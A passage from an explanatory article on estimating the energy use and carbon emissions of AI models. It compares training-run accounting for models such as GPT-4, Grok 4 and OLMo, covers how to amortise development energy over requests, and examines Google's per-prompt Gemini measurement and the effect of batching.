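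For Grok 4, Epoch AI had to estimate even the chip-hours, by scaling up from what it knew about the earlier Grok 3. It then multiplied by the chip's rated power of 0.7 kW and by three factors. The chips draw about three-quarters of their maximum on average, the other equipment brings the total to 2.03 times the chips' own use, and the PUE is 1.2:

246 million h × 0.7 kW × 0.75 × 2.03 × 1.2 = 315 GWh

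315 GWh × 490 g per kWh = 154,000 tonnes

Epoch AI rounds the electricity use to 310 GWh. It says the chip-hours are very uncertain because xAI's public statements are often vague, and any error in them would also affect the emissions estimate. Like the GPT-3 figure, this one excludes manufacturing and experiments.

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI has published the most complete accounts of its own models. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) measured chip power at sub-second intervals while building the institute's OLMo models, the largest of which has 13 billion parameters. The chips drew over 600 W while training and only about 100 W while saving progress, so using their rated power of 700 W would have overstated the total. The researchers did not measure the rest of the servers, so they call their figures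 a lower bound. They also attribute 13 g of emissions per chip-hour to manufacturing the hardware. At that rate, manufacturing would add about 3,200 tonnes, or 2%, to Grok 4's training figure.

| What the figure counts | BLOOM | GPT-3 | Grok 4 | OLMo series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rated power | Measured | Three-quarters of rated power | Measured |
| Rest of the servers | In the 50 t figure, as idle power | Yes | Yes | No |
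| Building overhead | In the 50 t figure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making the hardware | In the 50 t figure | No | No | Yes |
| Experiments and failed runs | Separate total | No | No | Yes |
| Headline emissions | 25 or 50 t | 552 t | 154,000 t | 493 t |

Boundaries can change even within one company's reports. According to Morrison and colleagues, Meta used the US average carbon intensity for its first Llama model, did not state which figure it used for Llama 2, and used the local grid's carbon intensity for Llama 3. A chart of the three models' emissions would partly show changes in accounting.

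### Two estimates for GPT-4

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training energy. Masley cites the Stanford AI Index's figure of 5,184 tonnes and a calculation by Kasper Groes Albin Ludvigsen, which is based on leaked details of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. Ludvigsen estimated that training used 51 to 62 GWh and would have emitted 12,456 to 14,994 tonnes on California's average grid. Masley's 15,000 tonnes is the top of that range, rounded.

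Masley attributes most of the gap between the two estimates to carbon intensity, but the Index probably also assumed less electricity. For 51 GWh to produce only 5,184 tonnes of emissions, the electricity would have to emit about 100 g per kWh, less than half of what Ludvigsen assumed for California.

Masley's estimate of 15,000 tonnes is deliberately high, but even that could be too low. On the average US grid, at 370 g per kWh, Ludvigsen's 51 to 62 GWh would emit 19,000 to 23,000 tonnes, and that covers only the final run. Nobody outside OpenAI and its suppliers knows which grid powered the training. The evidence supports a range of roughly 5,000 to 23,000 tonnes, which is wider than most articles give.

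A third estimate supports the higher end. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) fills in missing details with general assumptions and gives about 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4. The same method gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM, while people with access to the supercomputer calculated 50 to 80. The 220 figure is higher mainly because the method assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. An outside estimate of emissions can therefore be several times too high or too low, even when its electricity estimate is reasonable.

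### Experiments and failed runs

All the GPT-4 and Grok 4 figures so far are for a final run, and development compute can be several times larger.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate came from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computation as its final run. The midpoint of that range, on the scale the paper used, is the square root of 1.2 × 4, or about 2.2. Masley quotes this as a median across frontier models, which makes it sound like a measurement, but it is an assumption based on what was known about three models (GPT-3, BLOOM and Meta's OPT) and about Meta's computing in general.

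The measured cases fall within the range. Chips used 1,163 MWh across the whole BLOOM project, 2.7 times the 433 MWh used in the final run. Most of the difference went to trial models, the largest with 104 billion parameters. Including idle power and manufacture, Luccioni and colleagues put the project's emissions at about 124 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, although the separate items in their paper add up to nearer 140. The OPT developers estimated that their whole project's total was about twice the final run's.

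Morrison and colleagues found a lower ratio for OLMo. Development took 813 runs and used 459 MWh, while the final runs used 913 MWh, so the total was 1.5 times the energy of the final runs. However, their final runs include six models that they trained for internal experiments and never released. Moving those models' 84 MWh to development raises the ratio to about 1.7. Emissions were 159 tonnes from development, 312 from the final runs and 22 from manufacture, a total they equate to burning 6.5 tanker trucks of petrol. One of the final runs used 149 MWh of hydroelectric power, which they count as producing zero emissions.

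Small models can have much higher ratios. Strubell and colleagues found 4,789 training jobs over six months in the logs of a text-analysis model they had built. The project emitted 78,468 pounds of CO2 equivalent, about 2,000 times as much as training the model once. They could run thousands of jobs because the model took only days to train. Patterson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this with a model that takes a month, so developers of large models do most of their experimenting at a smaller scale.

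Newer evidence from Epoch AI suggests that large companies spend most of their research and development computing budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on this computing with the estimated cost of the final runs for their released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, and final runs accounted for 9.6% of it. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's. The rest went to experiments, computer-generated training data, basic research and unreleased models.

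| Case | Measure | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo series | Electricity | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| OPT | Emissions | About 2 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 assumption | Computation | 1.2 to 4, midpoint 2.2 |
| BLOOM | Chip electricity | 2.7 |
| MiniMax | Spending | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | Spending | 8.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 10.4 |

The spending ratios are higher partly because they measure something broader. Cottier and colleagues estimated what it takes to develop one model, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company's researchers ran, including work that may only benefit later models. The ratios also overstate the difference in energy use, because a rented chip costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, and chips are idle more often during experiments. At the Allen Institute, an idle chip drew about a sixth as much power as a busy one. The estimates for the final runs are uncertain,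 since Denain and Wu had to assume rental prices and how efficiently the companies used their chips. Even so, a final-run figure clearly leaves out most of what these companies spend on computing to develop models.

This affects Masley's comparison of GPT-4 with iPhones. He doubled GPT-4's figure based on BLOOM's increase from 25 to 50 tonnes, which he thought included failed runs. Using BLOOM's ratio of 2.7 instead gives about 40,000 tonnes, or a little over a day of iPhone production rather than just under one. That difference is too small to undermine his argument.

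The company-wide ratios make a bigger difference. If emissions followed spending, adding each model's share of its developer's other research would raise Masley's 80,000 tonnes for a current model to between 350,000 and 830,000 tonnes, or 11 to 25 days of iPhones. The top of that range is probably too high, for the reasons above, and Apple's manufacturing figure doesn't include Apple's research either. Whether to count research that also helps later models is a matter of judgement. But if every per-model figure leaves it out, the total for all of a company's models will miss most of the energy used to develop them.

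## Spread the one-off cost of training over the model's use

Amortising training over a model's use takes four numbers:

energy per request = inference energy + (m × final-run energy) ÷ number of requests

Inference energy is the electricity used to answer one request. The company running the model can measure it, and outsiders estimate it. Outsiders usually calculate final-run energy from the number of chips and the hours they ran. The multiplier m scales the final run up to include all development compute, so m = 1 counts only the final run and m = 4 means all development took four times as much compute as the final run. The number of requests is the total over the model's entire time in service.

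Nobody knows how many requests a model will serve until the company retires it. Kim and colleagues suggest using the number the developer expects, so the result is a forecast. For models that anyone can download and run, such as those of the Allen Institute for AI, even the developer cannot count the requests.

The multiplier is also uncertain. Cottier and colleagues put it between 1.2 and 4 in 2024, with a midpoint of 2.2, but newer measurements are higher. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that the final runs for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models took 1.49 million of 8.34 million chip-hours, which makes m about 5.6. They attribute the rise to the extra stages developers now add after the main training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers were right. Each stage needs its own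 experiments. Experiments and failed runs took 68.5% of the computing for the main training stage and more than 91% for every later stage.

The multiplier also depends on how new the idea is. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs from the French lab Kyutai, which built a speech model called Moshi. Developing the fairly standard text model inside Moshi took about 6.5 times the computing of its final training run. For the main speech model, which had few precedents, the ratio was about 40.

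### A worked illustration

Take an invented model whose final run used 50 GWh, roughly the usual estimate for GPT-4, and which stays in service for a year. At 100 million requests a day, it answers 36.5 billion requests:

50 billion Wh ÷ 36.5 billion requests = 1.4 Wh per request

At a billion requests a day, the share falls to 0.14 Wh. Multiplying by m gives the other rows:

| Multiplier m | 100 million requests a day | 1 billion requests a day |
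|---|---|---|
| 1 (final run only) | 1.4 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| 2.2 | 3.0 Wh | 0.30 Wh |
| 4 | 5.5 Wh | 0.55 Wh |
| 10 (OpenAI's 2024 spending ratio) | 13.7 Wh | 1.4 Wh |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. The training energy per request in this table ranges from less than half that figure to 40 times as much. If the final run had been the size of GPT-3's, at 1,287 MWh, a billion requests a day would bring the training energy down to 0.0035 Wh per request, or 1% of the inference energy. Retiring the model after six months would double every number in the table.

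The formula can also be used to test a common claim. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) states that a model answering a billion queries a day uses as much energy as its training run did within a few weeks. At 0.34 Wh each, those queries use 0.34 GWh a day. They would match GPT-3's final training run in four days, the 50 GWh run in about five months, and Grok 4's 310 GWh in two and a half years. The claim therefore holds for a small model with a huge audience but fails for recent large ones, even without a multiplier. With m = 4, the 50 GWh model would need about 19 months, by which time its developer may well have replaced it.

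Dividing training energy by the number of requests assigns as much of it to a one-line question as to an hour of work by a coding agent. Dividing by tokens or computing time is fairer. Training then adds a fixed percentage to the energy each request uses, and that percentage depends on how the developer splits its computing between training and inference.

### What published attempts include

Masley divides training emissions by users instead of requests. He spreads GPT-4's 15,000 tonnes of CO2 over the 100 to 200 million people he guesses were using ChatGPT each week at the time, and gets 75 to 150 g per user. For a current model, he divides 80,000 tonnes by 900 million weekly users and gets 89 g, about half the emissions from making a CD.

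For one person, 89 g is very little, but it isn't small compared with the emissions from that person's prompts. If 900 million people send ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day, the average user sends about 1,000 a year. At 0.34 Wh each on the average US grid, those prompts emit about 130 g. One training run therefore adds about 70% to a year of chatting, and two runs in a year would add more than the chatting emits. Including each model's share of its developer's other research, at the ratios Denain and Wu found in company spending, would raise the 89 g to somewhere between 390 and 920 g. Masley's advice to individuals would still hold, since the total is under a kilogram a year for each model.

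Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 Wh per free chatbot message but doesn't show how much of that is development. If half of it is, inference uses 0.3 Wh, which is close to Altman's figure, so the two estimates may differ less than they seem to.

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), the most thorough company study, reports a life cycle assessment of the French company's model Mistral Large 2, carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency. Training the model and using it for 18 months emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. A 400-token answer from Mistral's chatbot emits 1.14 g, excluding the user's device. Both figures include the manufacture of the servers.

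Mistral didn't separate training from inference in the 20,400 tonnes. The programmer Willison transcribed the study's chart, which combines the two in a single entry for 85.5% of the emissions and lists another 11% for server hardware. The news site The Decoder misread the combined figure as training alone. In February 2026 Willison still considered the study the best data available from any major lab, but still complained about the missing breakdown.

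The published numbers limit how many answers Large 2 can have given. Dividing 20,400 tonnes by 1.14 g gives 17.9 billion answers, which would leave nothing for training. At 10 billion answers, inference would account for a little over half of the total, and at 1 billion for about 6%. Mistral could settle the matter by publishing the ratio of inference to total impacts. It recommends that companies track this ratio to make sure that they amortise training instead of wasting it, but suggests that publishing it should be optional.

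### Does training happen only once?

A single finished model is trained once, but for the company that develops it, training is a recurring use of energy. Masley notes that developers often replace a model after months, and by then they have usually been working on its successor for some time. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "one-time training" with recurring inference, as do many popular explanations, but this is accurate only for a single model.

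Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the power capacity of OpenAI's computing at 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. About half of the 2025 computing went to research and training. Comparing only the final training runs can miss growth in the total. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but developing it probably took more computing overall, because OpenAI's research budget had grown from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

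Assigning a year's research energy to the same year's use avoids having to guess how long a model will last. OpenAI's capacity averaged about 1.1 GW over 2025 if it grew at a steady rate. Running at full power all year, that would use about 10 TWh. Split evenly between research and inference and spread over 2.5 billion prompts a day, this comes to 5.4 Wh of each per prompt. The inference figure is 16 times Altman's 0.34 Wh. Capacity overstates actual use, but most of the gap must come from work that the prompt count leaves out, such as agents, images and software built on OpenAI's models. That work should be assigned a share of the research energy too, so 5.4 Wh of research per prompt is too high. It is safer to apply the ratio of research to inference, here about one to one, to the energy of each request. A 0.34 Wh chat then becomes 0.68 Wh.

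### Why the published splits disagree

This method is only as accurate as the split it uses between training and inference, and published splits vary widely. Some of the best-known give inference a large majority. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* cites estimates of 80% to 90%, and Kim and colleagues take their figure of more than 90% from MIT Technology Review's investigation and a 2024 academic paper. Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity* includes an older split for Google. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Chowdhury and Zhao, 2025), Mosharaf Chowdhury, who runs a University of Michigan laboratory that measures AI's energy use, gave a range based on numbers he had heard from several providers. Epoch AI's figures for individual developers give research a much larger share.

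| Source | Whose computing | What counts as training | Measure | Training : inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Large language models | Not specified | Computing | Under 10 : over 90 |
| Brookings | AI in general | Not specified | Computing | 10 : 90 to 20 : 80 |
| Frazier and colleagues | Several providers | Training | Energy | 30 : 70 to 40 : 60 |
| Scientific American | Google, before ChatGPT | Training | Energy | 40 : 60 |
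| Epoch AI | OpenAI, 2025 | All research and training | Computing | About 50 : 50 |
| Epoch AI | Anthropic, 2025 | All research and training | Spending | 60 : 40 |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI, 2024 | All research and training | Spending | 74 : 26 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what people count as training. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training and $1.8 billion on inference, so inference was 26% of the two combined. Only about $0.5 billion of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. If only those runs count as training, inference makes up 79%, almost the share Brookings cites.

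Some computing is hard to classify as either training or inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a very large number of practice answers. This work accounted for 87% of the energy used in the stages specific to the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, and Morrison and colleagues describe it as functionally identical to serving users. A data-centre operator who sorted jobs by type could easily record it as inference, while the developer would record it as training.

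The splits also cover different groups of companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together use less than half of the world's AI computing. Suppose they used 45% and devoted half of it to research, while everyone else only ran finished models. Research would then be about 23% of the world total. Many other companies train models too, so the true share is probably higher. A sector-wide split is useful for forecasting electricity demand, but it would understate the training behind a ChatGPT answer.

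The OpenAI figures for 2024 also leave out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing when customers reach its models through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI did not before 2026. OpenAI's inference therefore looks smaller than it would under Anthropic's accounting. Spending figures also overstate the energy used for research, because experiments leave more rented chips idle.

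The 80% to 90% claims are the weakest basis for assigning training energy to a developer's users, since they don't specify whose computing they cover or whether experiments count. Chowdhury's range is second-hand, but it is for energy, the right quantity. Epoch AI's figures come from company disclosures and investor documents reported in the press, and they include all research. Uptime Institute's data-centre analysts consider the split between training and inference perhaps the largest uncertainty in projecting generative AI's energy use. For a single request, the plausible range is narrower than the table suggests. Adding 43% to the inference energy (a 30:70 split) gives a low estimate, and adding 100% (an even split) gives a reasonable central one for a leading developer in 2025. Training's share could fall from 2026 if use keeps growing faster than research.

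### Which users carry the cost

Even with perfect data, the result depends on which users the research is assigned to, and the choice of year matters a lot at a company that is growing quickly. If OpenAI's 2024 research is assigned to its 2024 users, it adds $2.80 to each dollar spent on inference. But much of that research went into models that people used in 2025, when OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on serving customers. Assigned to those users, the same research adds only about 60 cents per dollar. The second method matches costs to the people who benefit, but it can't be applied to this year's research until next year's use is known. Dividing training energy by the requests answered so far avoids the wait, but it gives a very high figure in a model's first month. The 50 GWh model with a billion requests a day would add 1.7 Wh per request after 30 days and 0.14 Wh after a year.

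Several models often share one base model. The final training runs for the larger Olmo 3 model used about 1,515 MWh on a shared base, then 98 MWh to turn it into a reasoning model and under 6 MWh to turn it into an ordinary chat model. Counting all of the base's energy toward both versions gives each a footprint of more than 1,500 MWh, and adding those footprints together would count the base twice. Denain and Wu count a base model's computing only once. The simplest fair way to give each version its own figure is to divide the base's energy according to how much people use each version. If the reasoning model handles three-quarters of the tokens, it is assigned three-quarters of the base's energy, or about 1,136 MWh, plus its own 98 MWh.

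Unreleased models and abandoned experiments have no users. Assigning their energy to the next released model can be unfair. For example, later developers can learn how to build a speech model like Moshi from Kyutai's experiments and skip many of them. A company can instead spread the energy of all its research over all use of its models, in proportion to the energy each use takes. This method is crude, but it leaves nothing out and doesn't require judging which experiment helped which model.

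López-Rauhut and colleagues distinguish attributional assessment, which divides up the impacts that belong to a product, from consequential assessment, which predicts what will change because of a decision. Everything above is attributional. A person deciding whether to send one more message needs a consequential assessment, and the only training that message can cause is future training.

If developers set their research budgets in proportion to use, 1% more use would eventually bring 1% more research, and the energy that extra use causes (the consequential share) would equal its proportional share of the total (the attributional share). If investors and competition set the budgets, an extra user would change almost nothing. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, less than it spent on computing for research alone, so users' payments couldn't have covered that research, though user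 numbers helped attract the investors who funded it. The true value lies between zero and the full proportional share. For a chat that takes 0.34 Wh to answer, with an equal amount assigned to development, the total is therefore between 0.34 and 0.68 Wh. Reporting the two parts separately, as "0.34 Wh to answer, plus up to 0.34 Wh for development", lets readers choose the figure that fits their question.

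### Raising a human

Altman made a very different argument about one-off energy use at a summit in India in February 2026. He said that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", counting 20 years of life and the food eaten in that time, and then added the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). Business Today's *It takes a lot of energy to train a human too* (2026) gives a fuller version of his remarks, in which he said the fair comparison is between the energy ChatGPT needs to answer a question "once its model is trained" and the energy a human needs. He thought AI had probably caught up on that measure.

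His comparison is consistent in that it leaves out both the model's training and the person's upbringing. But he had just counted upbringing to make the human's energy use look high. If upbringing counts, so does the energy used to develop the model, including experiments and failed runs, and each one-off amount has to be spread over everything it makes possible.

By a rough calculation, 20 years of food at 2,000 kilocalories (2.3 kWh) a day comes to about 17,000 kWh. Spread over 80,000 working hours, or 40 years of 2,000 hours, that is about 210 Wh an hour. The body also uses roughly 100 W while the person works. An answer that takes a person five minutes therefore uses about 26 Wh, of which 18 Wh is for upbringing and 8 Wh for the work itself. A chatbot answer uses 0.34 Wh, plus a training share of 0.14 to 5.5 Wh from the illustration above, for a total of about 0.5 to 6 Wh. On these assumptions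 Altman is right, whether or not upbringing and training are counted, provided that the chatbot's answer is as good and nobody has to spend five minutes checking it.

Including human evolution in the comparison doesn't help his case, because people designed the model and wrote the text it learned from. If the energy used by 100 billion ancestors counts toward the human's total, it should also count toward the AI's.

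The bigger problem is that the calculation doesn't correspond to any decision. People don't raise children in order to have questions answered, and a person eats much the same whether or not anyone asks them one. Giving the question to a chatbot therefore saves almost none of the 26 Wh and adds the chatbot's own 0.34 Wh. If only the energy that changes is counted, the chatbot's answer uses more than the person's.

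## Count everything that runs to serve a request

Altman's 0.34 Wh and Google's 0.24 Wh are both supposed to be the energy used to answer one chat message, excluding any share of training, but they may not cover the same equipment. An energy figure can include only the chip that runs the model, or it can also include the ordinary processors and memory in the same server, the building's cooling and power equipment, and the servers kept on standby for busy periods.

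### Google's measurement

In August 2025, Google published the most detailed account of the energy used to serve AI requests. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity used to answer text prompts to the Gemini chatbot in May 2025. The machines they metered contain accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, and a host with ordinary processors and memory.

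The researchers first listed every model that the Gemini app uses. The list includes models that users never see, which classify prompts, choose a model to answer them or rank possible answers. Google's records link each model to the machines that ran it. For those machines, the researchers read the power at the power supply units instead of assuming it from the chips' ratings. They also recorded how long each machine was reserved for a model and how much of that time it spent idle. Three formulas turn the readings into energy:

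total energy = machine power × hours reserved × PUE

overhead energy = machine power × hours reserved × (PUE − 1)

idle energy = idle power × idle hours

The researchers subtracted overhead and idle energy from the total to get the energy used by active machines, which they split between accelerators and host according to the power each drew. They then divided each part by the number of prompts served over a day or more, long enough that prompts cut off at the start or end make no difference.

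| Part | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| Accelerators, while working | 0.14 Wh |
| Processors and memory, while working | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle reserve machines | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 0.24 Wh |

Google keeps the reserve machines running to absorb sudden surges and equipment failures without making users wait. The overhead is small because its data centres have an average PUE of 1.09, which adds 9% to the 0.22 Wh total of the first three rows, or 0.02 Wh.

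The 0.24 Wh total is for a median text prompt. The researchers calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models, and reported the average for the model that answered the middle prompt. The total is therefore one model's average, and heavier prompts can use far more.

### The same prompts at 0.10 Wh

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated the figure that a typical benchmark would have given, and got 0.10 Wh. They counted only the energy that accelerators used while working. They also used data from only the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, to imitate a test in which the chips are always busy.

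The paper lists the other parts for those efficient sites too, so it is possible to separate the two changes:

| What is counted | Most efficient 10% of data centres | All data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Working accelerators | 0.10 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Everything in Google's boundary | 0.17 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

Choosing the best sites lowers the figure by a factor of 1.4, and counting only accelerators lowers it by a factor of 1.7. Together they account for the 2.4-fold gap.

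Google's public summary, *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), says a median Gemini text prompt uses 0.10 Wh if only active chips are counted. It calls this an optimistic scenario that reflects "theoretical efficiency", but doesn't mention that the figure also leaves out some of Google's data centres. Dividing 0.10 Wh by the full figure of 0.24 Wh therefore suggests that chips account for 42% of the energy, when they account for 58% across all of Google's data centres.

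### What Google left out

Google's boundary excludes training, data storage, the networks that carry a prompt to its data centres, and users' phones and computers. Elsworth and colleagues include only energy sources under Google's operational control, meaning those whose behaviour it can change. That is a good reason to leave out internet providers and users' devices, but not training, which Google does control. Elsworth and colleagues leave it to future work. If training and research take 30% to 50% of a developer's computing, they would add between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh to each prompt.

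Google's paper also leaves out most of the network inside the data centre, because Google considers its energy use negligible for a text prompt. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google gives no number to support this. Microsoft researchers add 10% for the network when estimating the energy use of a whole fleet of servers. The same addition would bring Google's figure to about 0.26 Wh.

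Users' devices could use more energy than any network. A laptop that draws 30 W uses 0.5 Wh in a minute, twice Google's figure for the prompt. A phone with an 8.4 Wh battery that lasts ten hours in use needs 0.014 Wh for the same minute. It makes sense to count the device if the person switched it on to ask the question, and to leave it out if it would have been on anyway.

Joshi, in *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact*, argues that Google picked the lightest use of generative AI and left out images and video. He also wants the total for all prompts, since a median hides the energy used by the heaviest ones. He has a strong case for this, because Google's method measures each model's total energy before dividing by the number of prompts, so Google must have had totals for the Gemini app's text models and chose not to publish them. Mytton adds that the study excludes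 Google's other AI products, including AI summaries in search, and may exclude data centres that other companies run for Google.

Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, accused Google of "hiding the critical information", according to Neowin's *Experts accuse Google of downplaying AI water use*. He was complaining about water, including the water that power plants use, so his criticism doesn't affect the 0.24 Wh figure. Masley's *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* replies to coverage that quoted Ren, and calls Google's study the most comprehensive report so far on individual prompts. Google says no third party has verified its data, but these critics mostly dispute what people infer from the figure. The figure is good evidence about an ordinary text prompt to Gemini in May 2025, but weak evidence about Google's AI as a whole.

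### Why busy chips use less energy per answer

Published figures also differ because chips handle different numbers of requests at once. To write each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Batching processes several requests together, so one pass through the parameters produces a token for each of them. Garland and Heneghan note that larger batches need more memory and can make each user wait longer, which limits their size.

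The Microsoft researchers put this into a formula. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, calculate:

energy per answer = PUE × server power × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens written per second

A server with eight H100 chips can draw up to 10.2 kW and typically draws about 70% of that while serving users. With a PUE of 1.2, it takes about 8.6 kW from the grid. Their median result is 0.31 Wh for an answer of about 300 tokens. Working backwards, the server must write roughly 2,300 tokens a second for all its users together:

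8,600 W × (300 ÷ 2,300) s ÷ 3,600 = 0.31 Wh

Suppose the same server answered one person at a time, at 100 tokens a second, so that the answer took three seconds. An H100 server draws 2 to 3 kW even when idle, according to *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026). If the server drew only 2.5 kW while it wrote the answer, which is unrealistically low, the answer would still use 2.5 Wh, eight times as much.

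Two benchmarks of the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, differ sixfold in energy per answer, although both measure mainly the chips. AI Energy Score, a project of Hugging Face and Salesforce, measures 1.72 Wh per answer. ML.ENERGY, from Chowdhury's laboratory at the University of Michigan, measures 0.28 Wh.

The main reason is that AI Energy Score gives the chip one request at a time. This keeps the test conditions identical, which helps people rank models. ML.ENERGY imitates a real service by sending a steady stream of requests, which the chip processes in batches. A later version of ML.ENERGY measured only 0.04 Wh for the same Llama model, which widens the gap to more than 40-fold. Batching may not explain the whole gap, since software and answer length can also differ between tests.

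Older measurements follow the same pattern. When Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM as a service for 18 days without batching, it used about 4 Wh per prompt. Another team measured about 0.3 Wh per prompt for a Llama model with 65 billion parameters while keeping its chips busy. BLOOM has 2.7 times as many parameters but used 13 times as much energy per prompt.

Oviedo and colleagues conclude that estimates from small or unoptimised tests overstate the energy use of large services by 4 to 20 times. They all work for Microsoft, which benefits from a low estimate, but the independent ML.ENERGY results support their conclusion. For Llama 3.1 70B, ML.ENERGY's figure is lower than theirs. Tests that run one request at a time should never be used to estimate the energy use of a ChatGPT answer.

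It may be a reasonable figure for a quiet server, though. A university that runs its own model for a few hundred staff can't fill large batches, and its server will be idle for much of the day. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* gives the example of an H100 server that draws 5.6 kW when busy and 2.5 kW when idle, and is busy 30% of the time. For every busy hour there are 2.3 idle ones:

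busy: 1 h × 5.6 kW = 5.6 kWh

idle: 2.3 h × 2.5 kW = 5.8 kWh

Idle time therefore doubles the energy behind each answer. By the paper's power figures, about half of the energy does no useful work. The paper puts this share at about 70%, but that is the share of time spent idle.

Google's idle machines add much less, only about a tenth of the energy its working ones use, because it has a huge number of users and moves models between machines as demand changes. Oviedo and colleagues assume more for a large fleet: 8% for uneven demand during the day, 10% for spare servers and 10% for the network, which together multiply energy use by 1.31. They apply this factor only to their totals for a billion queries, so their median of 0.31 Wh does not include it. With it, the median would be about 0.41 Wh.

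### Estimates from chip specifications

Before companies published any figures, outsiders had to estimate energy use from hardware specifications. The best-known estimate, about 3 Wh per ChatGPT question, comes from a 2023 paper by Alex de Vries, who now publishes as de Vries-Gao. He assumed a model with 175 billion parameters running on Nvidia's A100 chips. Oviedo and colleagues call this estimate outdated and note that it leaves out batching and the specialised software that large services use to run models.

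The 3 Wh estimate is too high for an ordinary chat answer today, but it may not have been at the time. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy of a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Gemini in 2024 was a different product from ChatGPT in 2023, so this doesn't prove de Vries right, but it shows how quickly a per-prompt figure can go out of date. Google's 0.24 Wh figure was 18 months old by November 2026.

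Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical ChatGPT question used about 0.3 Wh. It assumed that OpenAI's GPT-4o used about 100 billion parameters for each token and wrote 500 tokens, which takes about 100 trillion operations:

500 tokens × 100 billion parameters × 2 operations = 100 trillion operations

An H100 could in theory do this in about a tenth of a second. Including its share of the power used by the server and the building, each chip accounts for roughly 1 kW, so 0.3 Wh runs it for about one second. The estimate therefore implies that the chip reaches only a tenth of its top speed. If it reached a fifth, the answer would use 0.15 Wh. The size of GPT-4o is also a guess, since OpenAI has never published it.

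This kind of estimate is still useful for models that anyone can download, because their size is public. In *What’s the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, Wickham (2026) estimated the energy of the open model Kimi K3 on a server with eight newer Nvidia chips. Each chip is rated at 1.4 kW, so together they draw up to 11.2 kW. He added 1.5 kW for processors, networking and storage, then multiplied by the PUE.

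Wickham adds 13% to the chips' power for the rest of the server. Google's processors and memory add 43%, and *TokenPowerBench* (2025), which measures every component of a server, finds that the chips typically account for a little over 60% of its energy. Wickham's allowance is probably too low, and his chip figure is probably too high, because he uses the chips' peak power, while real chips spend much of their time below it. The two errors partly cancel out.

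### From the chip to the whole data centre

Many published figures cover only the chips, so anyone using those figures has to add the rest. MIT Technology Review's 2025 investigation doubled ML.ENERGY's chip measurements to cover cooling, other computing and other demands. Elsworth and colleagues compare this doubling with their own data, in which the full 0.24 Wh is 1.72 times the accelerators' 0.14 Wh. On that evidence, doubling slightly overestimates the total.

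But 1.72 is the right multiplier only for a company as efficient as Google. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the energy of the chips alone, cites an average PUE of about 1.56 from the Uptime Institute. If Google's machines stood in such a building, the multiplier would be about 2.5:

0.22 Wh × 1.56 ÷ 0.14 Wh = 2.45

Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4 implies a similar multiplier of 2.4, which also fits Ostrovsky's statement that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips. AI Energy Score suggests a lower multiplier of 1.56, based on adding 30% for the rest of the server and then applying a PUE of 1.2, but this leaves out idle machines. The best choice for Google's own data centres is 1.7, while a multiplier of 2 is sensible for an unknown data centre, though it could be slightly low.

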